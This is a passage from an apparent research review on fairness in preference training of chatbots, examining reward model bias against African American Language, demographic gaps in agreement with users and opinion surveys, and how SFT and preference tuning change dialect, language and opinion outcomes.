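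The match improved more for characters with more education (p < 0.001), but the effect was tiny. Each step up in education added 0.0008 to the improvement, so the difference between the lowest and highest of nine levels was less than 0.007. For social problems, such as conflict with friends, that difference was about 0.015. Age and income made no significant difference, and the main analyses did not include ethnicity or gender. The type of problem mattered far more than education. The match improved by roughly 0.03 for money and work problems but fell by roughly 0.05 for social ones, so training made the model worse at social problems by this measure.

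The education pattern remained when the judge's instructions omitted or shuffled the characters' profiles, so it probably came from the preferences that the language model wrote for the characters. Those preferences reflect the model's portrayal of people with different levels of education, which may be a caricature. The experiment usefully demonstrates how to measure unequal benefit from pooled preferences, but it is very weak evidence that real graduates benefit more.

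### Whether the group is better served

Most of these experiments measure how a model's answers changed, and none asks members of a group whether the changed model serves them better:

| Experiment | Source of the preferences | Text they concerned | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Real people | Answers to prompts about gender | Toxicity and emotional awareness, scored by GPT-4o mini |
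| Zhao and colleagues | Real survey respondents, who never saw the replies | Model-written arguments | Match with the group's survey answers |
| Ferrara and colleagues, names | Simulated annotators | Signed answers | Share of answers with each type of name |
| Ferrara and colleagues, length and formatting | Real people | Ordinary chatbot answers | Length and formatting |
| Berber and Oğuztüzün | Simulated people | Model-written responses to everyday problems | Match with each character's preferred response, scored by Llama 3 |

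Zhao and colleagues came closest, because they compared each copy with new answers from the group whose opinions it had learned. But a model can share a group's opinions without helping its members. None of the experiments tested requests written in a dialect, so they don't directly show whether feedback from AAL speakers would make a model understand AAL better.

There seems to be no published experiment in which members of two groups each judge chatbots trained on their own group's feedback and on the other's. Agis Lerner and colleagues made this comparison for content moderation classifiers, and the same design would work for chatbots. Let $S_{g,h}$ be the average rating that group $g$ gives to the model trained on group $h$'s feedback. The benefit to group A of training on its own feedback is

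$$S_{A,A} - S_{A,B}.$$

The benefit formula compares ratings of two models by the same people, so their generosity as raters cancels out. Comparing group A's rating of its own model with group B's rating of its own model, $S_{A,A} - S_{B,B}$, would be misleading because groups can differ in how generously they rate.

Recruiting enough people would be feasible. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation with 23,404 participants from 22 demographic groups in Britain and the United States, although they judged 28 existing models rather than models trained on one group's feedback. If people preferred the model trained on their own group's feedback in 53% of blind comparisons, about 2,200 independent comparisons per group would be enough to detect that preference with 80% power.

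Comparing demographic groups may miss important differences in preference. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) sorted real annotators by how they labelled tweets and trained a separate classifier for each of three clusters. Among the English-language annotators, gender, age, ethnicity, education and country had no significant association with cluster membership. If preferences about chatbot responses follow the same pattern, separate models trained on women's and men's feedback could be nearly identical because each group would contain much the same mixture of tastes, even though the choice of annotators matters a great deal.

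## Tests of reward models on dialect, identity and opinion

Bias is easier to measure in a reward model than in a chatbot, whose answers vary from run to run and are sometimes refusals. A reward model returns a single score for any prompt and answer, including answers no chatbot would write, so researchers can change a few words and see how the score changes. They can test the implicit reward of a DPO model the same way.

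Audits of reward models use three kinds of test:

- Accuracy tests start with prompts that each have a better and a worse answer. Researchers rewrite them in a dialect and count how often the better answer still scores higher.
- Score comparisons take two texts that differ only in dialect, or in the group they mention, and compare the raw scores.
- Agreement tests compare the scores with people's own choices, either between chatbot answers or between the options in an opinion survey.

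Raw scores are easy to misread. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, point out that the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a constant c(x), which depends on the prompt but not the answer, is added to every score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

The constant cancels in the loss, so training doesn't determine its value. It also cancels in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, because it multiplies every answer's unnormalized probability and Z(x) by the same factor. If an answer scores 3 when a woman asks and 4 when a man asks, that difference alone doesn't train a chatbot to treat them differently. The chatbot could learn to do so if the gaps between answers change, for example if a detailed answer beats a short one by two points when the man asks but loses by one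 point when the woman asks.

Scores from different reward models aren't on the same scale either. In a test of gendered pronouns in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (Ghazaryan and Dönmez, 2026), the average size of the score difference was 0.002 for one model and 27 for another, mostly because their scores are in different units. Accuracy avoids both problems because it depends only on which of two answers to the same prompt scores higher.

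### African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models, including DPO models, on RewardBench, a standard benchmark in which each prompt has a better and a worse answer. They removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 items, and used two rule-based programs to rewrite each prompt and both answers in African American Language (AAL). One program changes grammar and the other changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL speakers had judged each grammar rule correct at least 91.4% of the time. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the spelling program 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness.

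All 17 models were less accurate on the AAL version, by an average of 4 percentage points. The drops ranged from 1 to 7 points, and 12 were statistically significant. A 13-billion-parameter Tülu model had one of the largest, from 80% to 73%.

Some of the errors would make a chatbot less safe, and others less helpful. When the prompt was "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one reward model correctly scored a refusal above an answer that gave the PIN as 1234. When the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored the answer with the PIN higher. For the question "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?", which the programs had left unchanged, another model favoured a sympathetic reply when the answers were in standard English and a flat refusal when they were in AAL.

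Mire and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of AAL in preference datasets explains part of the drop. They didn't compare AAL with other unusual-looking text, such as misspelled standard English, so their test can't show how much of the drop is specific to the dialect. Elle (2026) made a similar comparison for language models in *The Dialect Tax*. AAL versions of reasoning problems lowered the models' accuracy by 3.1 percentage points, while misspelled or translated versions lowered it by 0.04 to 1.2 points. If reward models behave similarly, most of the drop is probably specific to the dialect.

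The accuracy test also differs from ordinary training because its answers are in AAL. A chatbot in training would usually write its candidate answers in standard English, even when the prompt is in AAL. The drop in accuracy might be smaller if only the prompt were in AAL.

Mire and colleagues also compared the raw scores of the AAL and standard versions of the same text, using the machine-translated benchmark and 2,365 pairs written by people, most of them tweets. In the table, Cohen's d is a standardised difference in scores, and positive values mean the standard version scored higher.

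| Text | Models scoring standard English higher | Models scoring AAL higher | No significant difference | Range of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 17 | 0 | 0 | 0.44 to 1.03 |
| Written by people | 6 | 9 | 2 | −0.65 to 0.34 |

The machine-translated results look like a strong and universal bias against AAL, but the human-written results do not. Mire and colleagues think this is partly because tweets are unlike chatbot answers, and partly because the human-written texts had no prompts, so the reward models scored them as replies to an empty message. The direction of translation may matter too, since the machine translation turned standard English into AAL, while people translated the human-written AAL texts into standard English. A reward model that gives lower scores to any altered or unnatural text would tend to favour standard English in the first dataset and AAL in the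 second.

The human-written pairs are better evidence about real AAL, and they give little support to the idea that reward models generally penalise it. The benchmark is closer to what reward models score in training, but its AAL is artificial. Settling the question would require prompts and answers written by AAL speakers, which Mire and colleagues recommend collecting.

They also tested whether the dialect of the prompt changes which dialect scores higher in the answer. All 17 models scored standard English answers above AAL ones, even when the prompt was in AAL. The gap was only slightly smaller for AAL prompts (d between 0.34 and 0.85) than for standard English prompts (0.39 to 0.96). These comparisons hold the prompt fixed, so the unknown constant does not affect them. Training on such scores would discourage a chatbot from replying in AAL.

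It is less clear that this would harm AAL speakers. Mire and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Finch and colleagues in which AAL speakers rated a chatbot that used AAL as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Many AAL speakers may want a chatbot to understand AAL without imitating it. A reward model could support that only if it scored answers to AAL prompts as accurately as answers to other prompts.

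Elle repeated the dialect test on ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each problem had an AAL version and a standard English version, both paired with the same correct answer. Average scores differed significantly between dialects in eight of the ten models, but the effects were small (d of 0.25 or less) and their direction depended on the task. Scores were higher with standard English for algorithm problems and with AAL for logic and planning problems. Because this test compares one answer under two prompts, it measures the constant that training does not constrain. The results therefore neither confirm nor contradict the drop in accuracy that Mire and colleagues found.

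Elle also scored single words and word fragments as answers to one fixed prompt asking for the greatest thing ever. Fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard ones, such as "regardless". These scores are comparable, and they are evidence against the idea that reward models simply penalise dialect vocabulary. But "regardless" is a strange answer to that question in any dialect, so the test gives little evidence about how reward models score full replies.

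### Users' choices and survey answers

Reward models can also be a poor fit for the preferences of users who write in standard English. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, using PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers in their own conversations with chatbots. For nine reward models, they calculated how often the model ranked each pair of answers in the same order as the participant who had rated them. They then grouped participants by each of nine attributes and measured the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement.

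| Attribute | Average gap, in percentage points | Range across models | Models with p < 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 | 8 of 9 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 | 4 of 9 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 | 9 of 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2.5–6.0 | 2 of 9 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 | 8 of 9 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 1.3–5.3 | 8 of 9 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 2.0–7.3 | 7 of 9 |
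| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 | 4 of 9 |

The large gap for religion may partly reflect the number of religious groups, because the gap between the highest and lowest group tends to grow as groups are added, even when they differ only by chance. If a reward model's true agreement rate is 60% for every group and each group supplies 200 comparisons, the expected gap is about 6 points with three groups and about 11 with ten. Religion has many more categories than gender, and some are probably small, which would widen the gap further. The p-values are a better guide than the size of the gap, although they are likely to be too low because many comparisons come from the same person and even the same conversation.

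Ethnicity and location still stand out, because nearly every model has a significant gap for both. These gaps could exist even if the reward models reflect every group's tastes equally well. PRISM's participants chose their own topics, so one group may have asked more questions on which people tend to disagree regardless of group. Some groups may also have rated less consistently. Restricting the comparison to similar prompts would help, but it would leave far fewer ratings.

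Li and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each group, and had reward models score the answers. "Non-religious" answers averaged −6.3, "Christian" ones −6.9 and "Muslim" ones −7.1. "White" answers scored slightly higher than "Black" ones, −5.5 against −5.8. The reward models were scoring GPT-4o's impressions of these groups, and those impressions may be caricatures. Occhipinti and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models exaggerate group differences when told to answer as a Black annotator, so a low score may be due to the exaggeration.

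Survey data avoid this problem because the opinions come from real people. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle took 493 questions from American opinion surveys and had seven reward models score every option. To compare the scores with people's answers, Elle turned them into shares with the softmax function:

$$P(c \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{r(q,c')}}$$

Here q is the question, c is one of its options, and the sum covers all the options. The closer these shares were to a group's actual answers, the higher the model's alignment with that group.

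Overall alignment depended mostly on the reward model, but the ranking of groups was more consistent across models. The average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.67 across 60 groups. It was higher among income groups (0.91) and political parties (0.83), and much lower among ethnic groups (0.30). On average, the models matched people from the American South and people with less formal education best, and some religious groups and people with more extreme political views worst.

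Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions. Part of this pattern may come from the scale of the scores, which is arbitrary but affects their softmax shares. If two options score 0.2 apart, their shares are 55% and 45%. If another model has the same preferences but its scores are ten times as large, the options score 2 apart and their shares are 88% and 12%. A model with a narrow range of scores will produce nearly equal shares on every question, which will resemble the answers of any group whose members are evenly divided. Groups with strong, one-sided opinions will always look badly represented by such a model. Ranking the groups against a baseline that gives every option the same score would be a useful check.

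The same experiments suggest that describing a group in the prompt does little to align a reward model with that group. Elle added the description in three ways. The effects were small, and most models matched the group better without the description.

### Whether better reward models are fairer

*Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence from eight reward models that bias falls as performance on general benchmarks improves, as would be expected if biased scores were simply a sign of a weak reward model. Its "demographic groups" are eight fields of research, which it treats as occupations: physics, mathematics, computer science, economics, electrical engineering, system science, quantitative biology and quantitative finance. No users took part, and the data don't cover race, gender, dialect or nationality.

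For each field, Song and colleagues collected 2,000 papers from the preprint server arXiv. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the paper's real abstract. They reasoned that a fair reward model should give every field the same average score, because experts had written all the abstracts. None of the eight reward models did this. But each field's average is based on different prompts, so the differences between fields could come entirely from prompt-specific constants that have no effect on training.

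The claim that better models are fairer depends on Song and colleagues' decision to divide the largest gap between two fields by the model's average score. The two models that ranked highest on RewardBench had the smallest results, 12% and 10%, while the others ranged from 40% to 263% in absolute value. Dividing by the average makes little sense for scores with no natural zero. If two fields average 1 and 2, the measure is 67%. Adding 10 to every score lowers it to 9% but would not change a chatbot trained on the scores.

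Song and colleagues also report F-statistics, which compare the variation between fields with the variation within them and do not have this flaw. The top model on RewardBench had the second-largest F-statistic of the eight, making it the second worst. Among the other seven, models that ranked higher on RewardBench tended to have smaller F-statistics (a rank correlation of 0.93). Across all eight, the correlation is 0.45, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

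Ghazaryan and Dönmez provide a better test, with 27 reward models and data about social groups. They used StereoSet, a dataset in which a short text about a person has a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation. The overall result for a model can be misleading, as one from the Skywork series shows:

| Type of stereotype | Pairs | Anti-stereotyped continuation scored higher |
|---|---|---|
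| Gender | 242 | 36% |
| Profession | 827 | 42% |
| Race | 976 | 57% |
| Religion | 78 | 60% |
| All | 2,123 | 49% |

The 49% overall looks almost perfectly neutral, but only because opposite tendencies cancel out.

RewardBench scores were available for 24 of the models. Models with higher scores were more likely to avoid stereotypes about race (a correlation of 0.56) and religion (0.52), but not gender (−0.37, p = 0.07). The negative correlation for gender mostly reflects a difference between dedicated reward models and DPO models, so it does not show that better reward models are more sexist. Among the 16 dedicated reward models, 12 significantly favoured gender stereotypes and none significantly favoured the reverse, and this tendency appeared at every level of benchmark performance.

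Even for race and religion, improving a given reward model probably would not help. The correlations disappeared when Ghazaryan and Dönmez compared only reward models whose base models came from the same family. Newer families may avoid these stereotypes for reasons largely unrelated to the skills that RewardBench measures.

A reward model that avoids stereotypes can also undervalue relevance. Of the five models that Ghazaryan and Dönmez studied closely, one from the InternLM2 series avoided racial and religious stereotypes most strongly. It also scored an irrelevant sentence above a coherent but stereotyped one in 56% of pairs. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, the model strongly favoured the coherent sentence, but it also began to favour stereotypes overall. Because the result depends so much on the wording of the prompt, it is a weak basis for ranking models.

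Other audits also give little reason to expect general improvement. In Mire and colleagues' results, a model's accuracy on standard English barely predicts how much accuracy it loses on AAL (correlation about 0.16). Li and colleagues suggest that larger reward models tend to be fairer, but the largest they tested, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest gap for age and the largest for religion.

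### From reward scores to a chatbot's behaviour

A biased reward model affects users only if the chatbot trained on it learns the bias. Ryan and colleagues tested chat models on dialects, languages and national opinions before and after fine-tuning, and found a clear case in which the chatbot did not seem to learn the reward model's bias.

They examined the reward model behind Starling, a chatbot built on Mistral 7B. From the Reddit forum AskReddit they collected 554 questions about countries, such as which has the best flag. They had ChatGPT write a template answer to each question, checked the templates by hand and filled in the names of 181 countries. For each question, they ranked the countries by the reward model's scores, which were comparable because all the answers were to the same question. They reversed the ranking for unflattering questions, such as which country people never want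 to visit, and then averaged each country's rank across the questions.

Among the roughly 20 countries that also appeared in Gallup polls, the reward model's ranking was close to that of American adults. The correlation was 0.93 with a 2017 poll and 0.85 with one from 2023. Britain, Canada and Japan ranked highest, and North Korea ranked lowest. The reward model had learned these preferences from GPT-4's rankings of answers, not directly from American annotators. The preferences were less uniform than the correlation suggests. Britain's average rank was about 68th of 181, so dozens of countries scored higher on a typical question. Among all 181 countries, Morocco ranked first.

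Ryan and colleagues then ranked the countries by the probability the chatbot itself assigned to each answer. Starling's ranking had little in common with its reward model's but closely resembled those of the other models built on Mistral 7B, including the base model.

They attribute this to the training prompts, which probably included few questions asking for opinions about countries. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores only the chatbot's answers to these prompts. If no prompt asks for such opinions, the reward model's preferences among countries never affect a score, and the chatbot keeps the preferences it acquired in pretraining.

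This is plausible, but Ryan and colleagues did not add country questions to the prompts and retrain the model to test it. Fine-tuning can also affect topics outside the training data. For example, Zhao and colleagues' Democratic and Republican copies gave different replies to personal problems. Another possible explanation is that the starting model's probabilities outweighed the rewards.

Suppose "France" is 100 times as probable as "Morocco" before training because people write about France more often. If Morocco's reward is 0.3 higher and β is 0.1, training multiplies Morocco's probability relative to France's by about 20. France is still five times as probable, so the ranking stays the same despite a large effect. A more sensitive test would compare the reward scores with the change in each answer's log-probability between OpenChat 3.5, the SFT model Starling started from, and Starling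 itself.

Demir and colleagues found the opposite when the training prompts did mention the groups. They trained a small Qwen3 model with supervised fine-tuning on 10,000 prompts that made no reference to people, then with reinforcement learning on pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or White, or female or male. The Skywork reward model they used gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt described a White or male person. That difference alone could be a harmless constant, but it was larger for answers the language model had written to those prompts, so the reward model also scored the answers themselves differently by group.

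After 1,000 training steps, the chatbot's answers to the two versions of a prompt differed more than before. Demir and colleagues checked this by taking the answers written for one group, changing the words that referred to the group, and scoring them under the other group's prompt. These reworded answers scored about as well as the answers written for that prompt before reinforcement learning, but worse afterwards. The gap between groups also grew on a separate test of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan.

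The reward model may not have caused all of this. The starting model was not very helpful, so its answers could not differ much in quality. Penalising differences in reward during training slowed the growth of the gap but did not stop it. Still, Ryan and colleagues' explanation would predict the contrast with Starling, although the two experiments differ in many ways besides their prompts. Choi and colleagues have proved that fairness in a reward model can carry over to the model fine-tuned with it, which fits the Skywork result better than the Starling one.

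The reward model's scores are therefore not enough to predict how a chatbot will treat AAL speakers. If the training prompts include no AAL, the lower accuracy that Mire and colleagues measured does not affect training, and the chatbot's treatment of AAL speakers depends on how what it learns from standard English carries over to AAL. If the prompts do include AAL, the reward model will pick the worse answer more often for those prompts, and the chatbot will learn less from them. The reward model's preference for answers in standard English matters only if the chatbot already writes in AAL sometimes.

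Reward scores affect users more directly in best-of-n sampling, where the chatbot writes several answers and the user sees the one with the highest score. At the accuracy Mire and colleagues measured, the 13-billion-parameter Tülu reward model would choose the better of two answers 80% of the time in standard English and 73% of the time in AAL, even if the chatbot itself had learned no bias.

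## Dialects, languages and national opinions before and after fine-tuning

The most direct evidence comes from comparing the same model before and after each training stage. Ryan and colleagues did this in 2024 for English dialects, other languages and national opinions. They used nine openly available models of about 7 billion parameters each: two base models (Llama 2 and Mistral), three SFT versions and four chat models (Llama 2 Chat, Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling). Of the chat models, only Tülu 2, Zephyr and Starling have public SFT versions, and all three learned from GPT-4's preferences, so the study cannot isolate the effect of human preferences.

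### American, Indian and Nigerian English

The dialect test uses transcripts of a game like Taboo, in which one player gives hints about a secret word while avoiding certain other words. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. In one American game, the hints described the owner of a company whose symbol was a bitten fruit, and the answer was Steve Jobs. Ryan and colleagues kept only games that ended in a correct guess, cut each transcript just before that guess and asked the models for the answer.

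The base models rarely succeeded. Accuracy was about 5% for Llama 2 and 8% for Mistral, and the gap between dialects was about 1 percentage point. SFT helped speakers of all three dialects, but by very different amounts:

| SFT version of Mistral | Gain, American English | Gain, Nigerian English | Gain, Indian English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | 29.3 points | 20.3 points | 15.2 points |
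| OpenChat 3.5 (later Starling) | 36.3 points | 27.9 points | 20.3 points |

OpenChat's accuracy rose from about 8% to roughly 44% for American, 36% for Nigerian and 28% for Indian English. The largest gap that Ryan and colleagues found in any fine-tuned model was 17.1 points. In OpenChat, SFT alone widened the gap between American and Indian English by 16 points, so little of the gap can be attributed to the preference stage.

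The preference stage changed accuracy much less. From Mistral SFT to Zephyr, only the improvement in American English was significant. From OpenChat to Starling, no change was significant, although Nigerian English had the largest drop. Ryan and colleagues take this as evidence that preference tuning widens the gap too. This evidence is weak, because a significant change for one group and a non-significant change for another do not show that the two changes differ.

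The tiny gap in the base models may also be misleading, because base models often fail to give a usable answer. An additional test with Qwen1.5 shows how much the format matters. The chat version at first did worse than the base model because it explained its guesses and ran past the 10-token limit. It improved with its chat template and a 100-token limit, and it did best on American English.

Elle measured how well nine base models predict the text of reasoning problems written in standard English and in AAL, a test that does not depend on the format of the models' answers. All nine predicted the AAL versions less well, by an average of 0.56 nats per token, so the typical probability of the next token was about 43% lower. Some disadvantage for AAL therefore exists before any post-training. This does not prove that Mistral had a hidden gap for Indian or Nigerian English, and text that is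 harder to predict does not necessarily get a worse answer.

Each group also played its own games, so the words, the hints and the quality of the transcripts could all differ. If the Indian games were harder to solve from a transcript, a gap would appear as soon as a model became able to play. A better test would have speakers of each dialect give hints for the same words, and human guessers would do equally well with each dialect's hints.

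Fine-tuning did not favour American English in every model. Yi-6B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, gained 7.4 points on Indian English after SFT, 4.0 on American and 2.4 on Nigerian. Yi's developers used no preference stage, so this is further evidence that SFT alone can change dialect gaps in either direction.

### Later studies of dialect

Researchers have since run similar comparisons on newer models. The accuracy results support the finding that SFT matters more than the preference stage, but not that SFT always widens the gap.

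Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, trained models themselves. They continued the pretraining of three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from 18 varieties of English, then applied SFT with ordinary answers. Finally they tried three preference methods, DPO and two kinds of reinforcement learning, all of which rewarded dialect features. Their tests included GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, and VALUE, a version of it in AAL. The table shows the GLUE score minus the VALUE score, in points:

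| Model | Start | After continued pretraining | After SFT | After the preference stage (range over three methods) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 12.3 | 8.8 | −1.6 | −2.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7 | 7.8 | 5.5 | 5.4 to 6.1 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.0 | 8.3 | 7.1 | 5.9 to 7.7 |

Continued pretraining and SFT both narrowed the gap in all three models, while the preference methods changed it by at most 1.2 points. But AAL scores did not always improve when the gap narrowed. Llama's AAL score barely changed after SFT (43.2 to 43.8), and the gap shrank mainly because its score in standard English fell from 52.9 to 49.3. Gemma got worse in both. Only Qwen improved substantially in AAL, from 56.1 to 65.6. Oddly, Qwen then did better in AAL than in standard English on tasks that should be equivalent, so differences of a few points probably mean little.

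Painter and colleagues found that the preference methods visibly changed how the models wrote, which benchmarks of understanding cannot detect. In *Answering in the User's Variety*, Kou, Li and colleagues (2026) studied writing style in ten openly released models, mostly from the OLMo and Tülu families. They wrote 287 requests in standard American English and in other varieties, then measured how far the replies followed the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies to the different versions differed as much as the requests did, and 0 means they did not differ at all.

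For OLMo 2 7B, the score for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after SFT and 0.058 after DPO, so more than half of the decline came from DPO. The score for AAL was only 0.022 in the base model and close to zero after SFT, so DPO could barely lower it further. A final stage of reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers changed little. The finished model treated British and AAL users more alike than the base model did because it followed neither group's usage.

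Kou and colleagues also looked for preferences that are not visible in the replies. For pairs of replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and one in standard English, they calculated how each training stage had changed the relative probability of the two. After adjustment for reply length and starting probability, DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAL and Singlish (colloquial Singapore English) in all ten models. Without the adjustment, the result was reversed in the largest OLMo 2 model.

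The average difference was 0.020 nats per token. Over a 100-token reply, that changes the relative odds by a factor of about seven, but a reply that was already very improbable would still almost never appear. SFT produced the same contrast, so the preference stage is not its only source. The contrast may not reflect social prestige, because the British and Australian features were spellings, while those of AAL and Singlish were mostly grammar and vocabulary.

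This difference is in style, not accuracy. The survey that Mire and colleagues cite suggests that a chatbot that replies to everyone in standard English may suit many AAL speakers. After fine-tuning, OLMo 2 7B could still write AAL when a user asked for it, producing AAL features at 57% of their rate in authentic text.

### Languages other than English

Ryan and colleagues used two tests in nine languages: Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. In the first, the model answers multiple-choice questions about a short passage. In the second, it answers a question by copying text from a passage.

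On the multiple-choice test, post-training improved most languages and never made one significantly worse. Tülu improved in all nine. English gained the most, however, so its lead over the other languages grew even though all of them improved. Results on the copying test were more mixed. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, but Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models lost accuracy in Bengali:

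| Chat model | Change in Bengali from base model, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | −12.7 |
| Zephyr | −9.7 |
| Tülu 2 | −8.2 |
| Starling | −0.8 |

The gains are surprising because the developers intended these models to be English assistants. Ryan and colleagues attribute them to the SFT data. They ran two language-identification programs on Tülu's examples and found that 13.1% were not in English, mostly because users had shared ChatGPT conversations in other languages. Only 71 of roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali. Zephyr's SFT data were 99.9% English and contained no Bengali.

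This explanation fits the broad pattern but not all of the details. With the same 71 examples, Tülu became less accurate in Bengali at copying answers but more accurate on multiple-choice questions. Perhaps SFT taught general skills that carry over to any language the base model can read, while copying an exact phrase depends more on practice in that language. The models also differed in many ways besides the languages in their SFT data. Ryan and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test the effect of changing one part of the procedure because they trained no models themselves.

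*Multi-SFT* (2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of language by comparing models trained on multilingual SFT data with models trained on data from the same sources in the original English. The multilingual data gave better results on multilingual tests for seven of nine models. The English data gave better results on English tests, also for seven of nine, but mostly by small margins. This is good evidence that the languages in the SFT data matter, and that covering more of them makes models only slightly worse for English speakers.

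Removing other languages from the training data to concentrate on English may not help. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report on OLMo 2, describes an attempt with the Tülu 3 examples in which removing the multilingual data lowered the average benchmark score by about half a point.

Preference training seems to have less effect on knowledge in other languages, although the evidence comes from safety training. *MPO* (2025) gives scores on a translated version of the MMLU knowledge test for a Llama 3.1 model and for versions of it trained with SFT and with DPO:

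| Language | Starting model | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67.7% | 67.3% | 67.1% |
| Korean | 43.3% | 47.0% | 47.3% |
| Arabic | 47.6% | 42.6% | 41.8% |
| Bengali | 41.4% | 40.6% | 39.8% |
| Swahili | 40.6% | 39.2% | 38.2% |
| Average of seven languages | 48.5% | 47.9% | 47.7% |

Scores in Korean and Arabic changed by several points, which the average does not show, but the SFT and DPO versions differ by no more than 1 point in any of these languages. Scores fell less in English than in Bengali and Swahili, so the English lead over each grew by 1 or 2 points. For two other models, the averages after SFT and DPO differed by half a point or less.

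Some developers deliberately teach new languages during SFT. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) includes data in Wolof, a West African language, in no other post-training stage, and uses DPO to recover general skills. A preference stage with few examples in a language gives little information about what its speakers prefer, even if it doesn't harm the model's command of the language.

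### Opinions

An earlier study linked human feedback to a shift in the opinions models reflect. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 survey questions from the Pew Research Center. They compared the probability each model gave to each option with the answers of 60 American demographic groups. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and on an ordered scale, choosing a nearby option lowers the score less than choosing the opposite end.

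| Group | OpenAI's base model davinci | Fine-tuned text-davinci-003 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 |
| Income below $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | −0.109 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | −0.069 |

The fine-tuned model matched all of these groups less well than the base model did. The match declined more for conservatives and people with low incomes than for liberals and people with high incomes. The base model had matched the poorest group more closely than the richest, but fine-tuning reversed that order.

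The general decline came partly from how concentrated the answers were. On most questions, text-davinci-003 gave one option a probability above 99%. Suppose 60% of a group answers yes and 40% no. A model that always says yes scores 0.6 on this measure, while one that gives each answer half the time scores 0.9, even though the first gives the majority answer. Santurkar and colleagues therefore also compared the models with each political group's most common answers. On contentious topics, text-davinci-003 came close to those of liberals and moderates. It had moved towards certain groups' views but no longer reflected the disagreement within those groups, much as the theory of preference collapse predicts.

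AI21's fine-tuned model behaved more like a base model. Its scores moved in the same direction as OpenAI's, but the shift from conservatives towards liberals was a little over half as large and the shift towards high incomes about a fifth as large. So human feedback does not have one fixed political effect. Public descriptions of the models were incomplete, and Santurkar and colleagues warn that AI21's base model may already have had some instruction tuning.

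The groups that OpenAI's models matched best resemble InstructGPT's labellers, who were educated and mostly young. The resemblance is suggestive, but Santurkar and colleagues note that the annotators and data behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. The comparison also covers all of post-training, so SFT could have caused much of the shift. Some groups, such as people over 65 and widowed people, matched poorly with every model, including the base models, so fine-tuning cannot fully explain their poor match.

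Ryan and colleagues extended the comparison to other countries with 245 questions that surveys had asked in the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. On whether drinking alcohol is morally unacceptable, for instance, 16% of Americans agreed, as did 14% of Germans, 69% of Nigerians and 86% of Jordanians. For each model, they subtracted its similarity to another country's answers from its similarity to American answers:

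| Country compared with the United States | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3 points | 4.5 points |
| China | 1.4 points | 3.1 points |
| Nigeria | −2.5 points | 3.5 points |

All of the base models were closer to Nigerian than to American opinion, but after fine-tuning all of the chat models were closer to American opinion. Similarity to Germany and Australia did not change significantly relative to the United States, so the models shifted towards a group of countries with similar answers, not only towards America. The shift also appeared in Yi, which had a Chinese developer and no preference stage, so it does not require American annotators or preference training.

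In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) ran the kind of controlled experiment that Ryan and colleagues could not. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 base models with SFT on one of two datasets, then with one of three preference methods. Throughout training, they asked the models 550 questions about topics such as immigration and abortion, and had GPT-4o classify each answer as supportive, opposed or neutral.

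The choice of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data had a large effect on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's answers about immigration. Fine-tuning on real ChatGPT conversations raised its average probability of a neutral answer by 38 points, mostly in the first tenth of training. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions, barely changed neutrality but raised support for immigration by 15 points.

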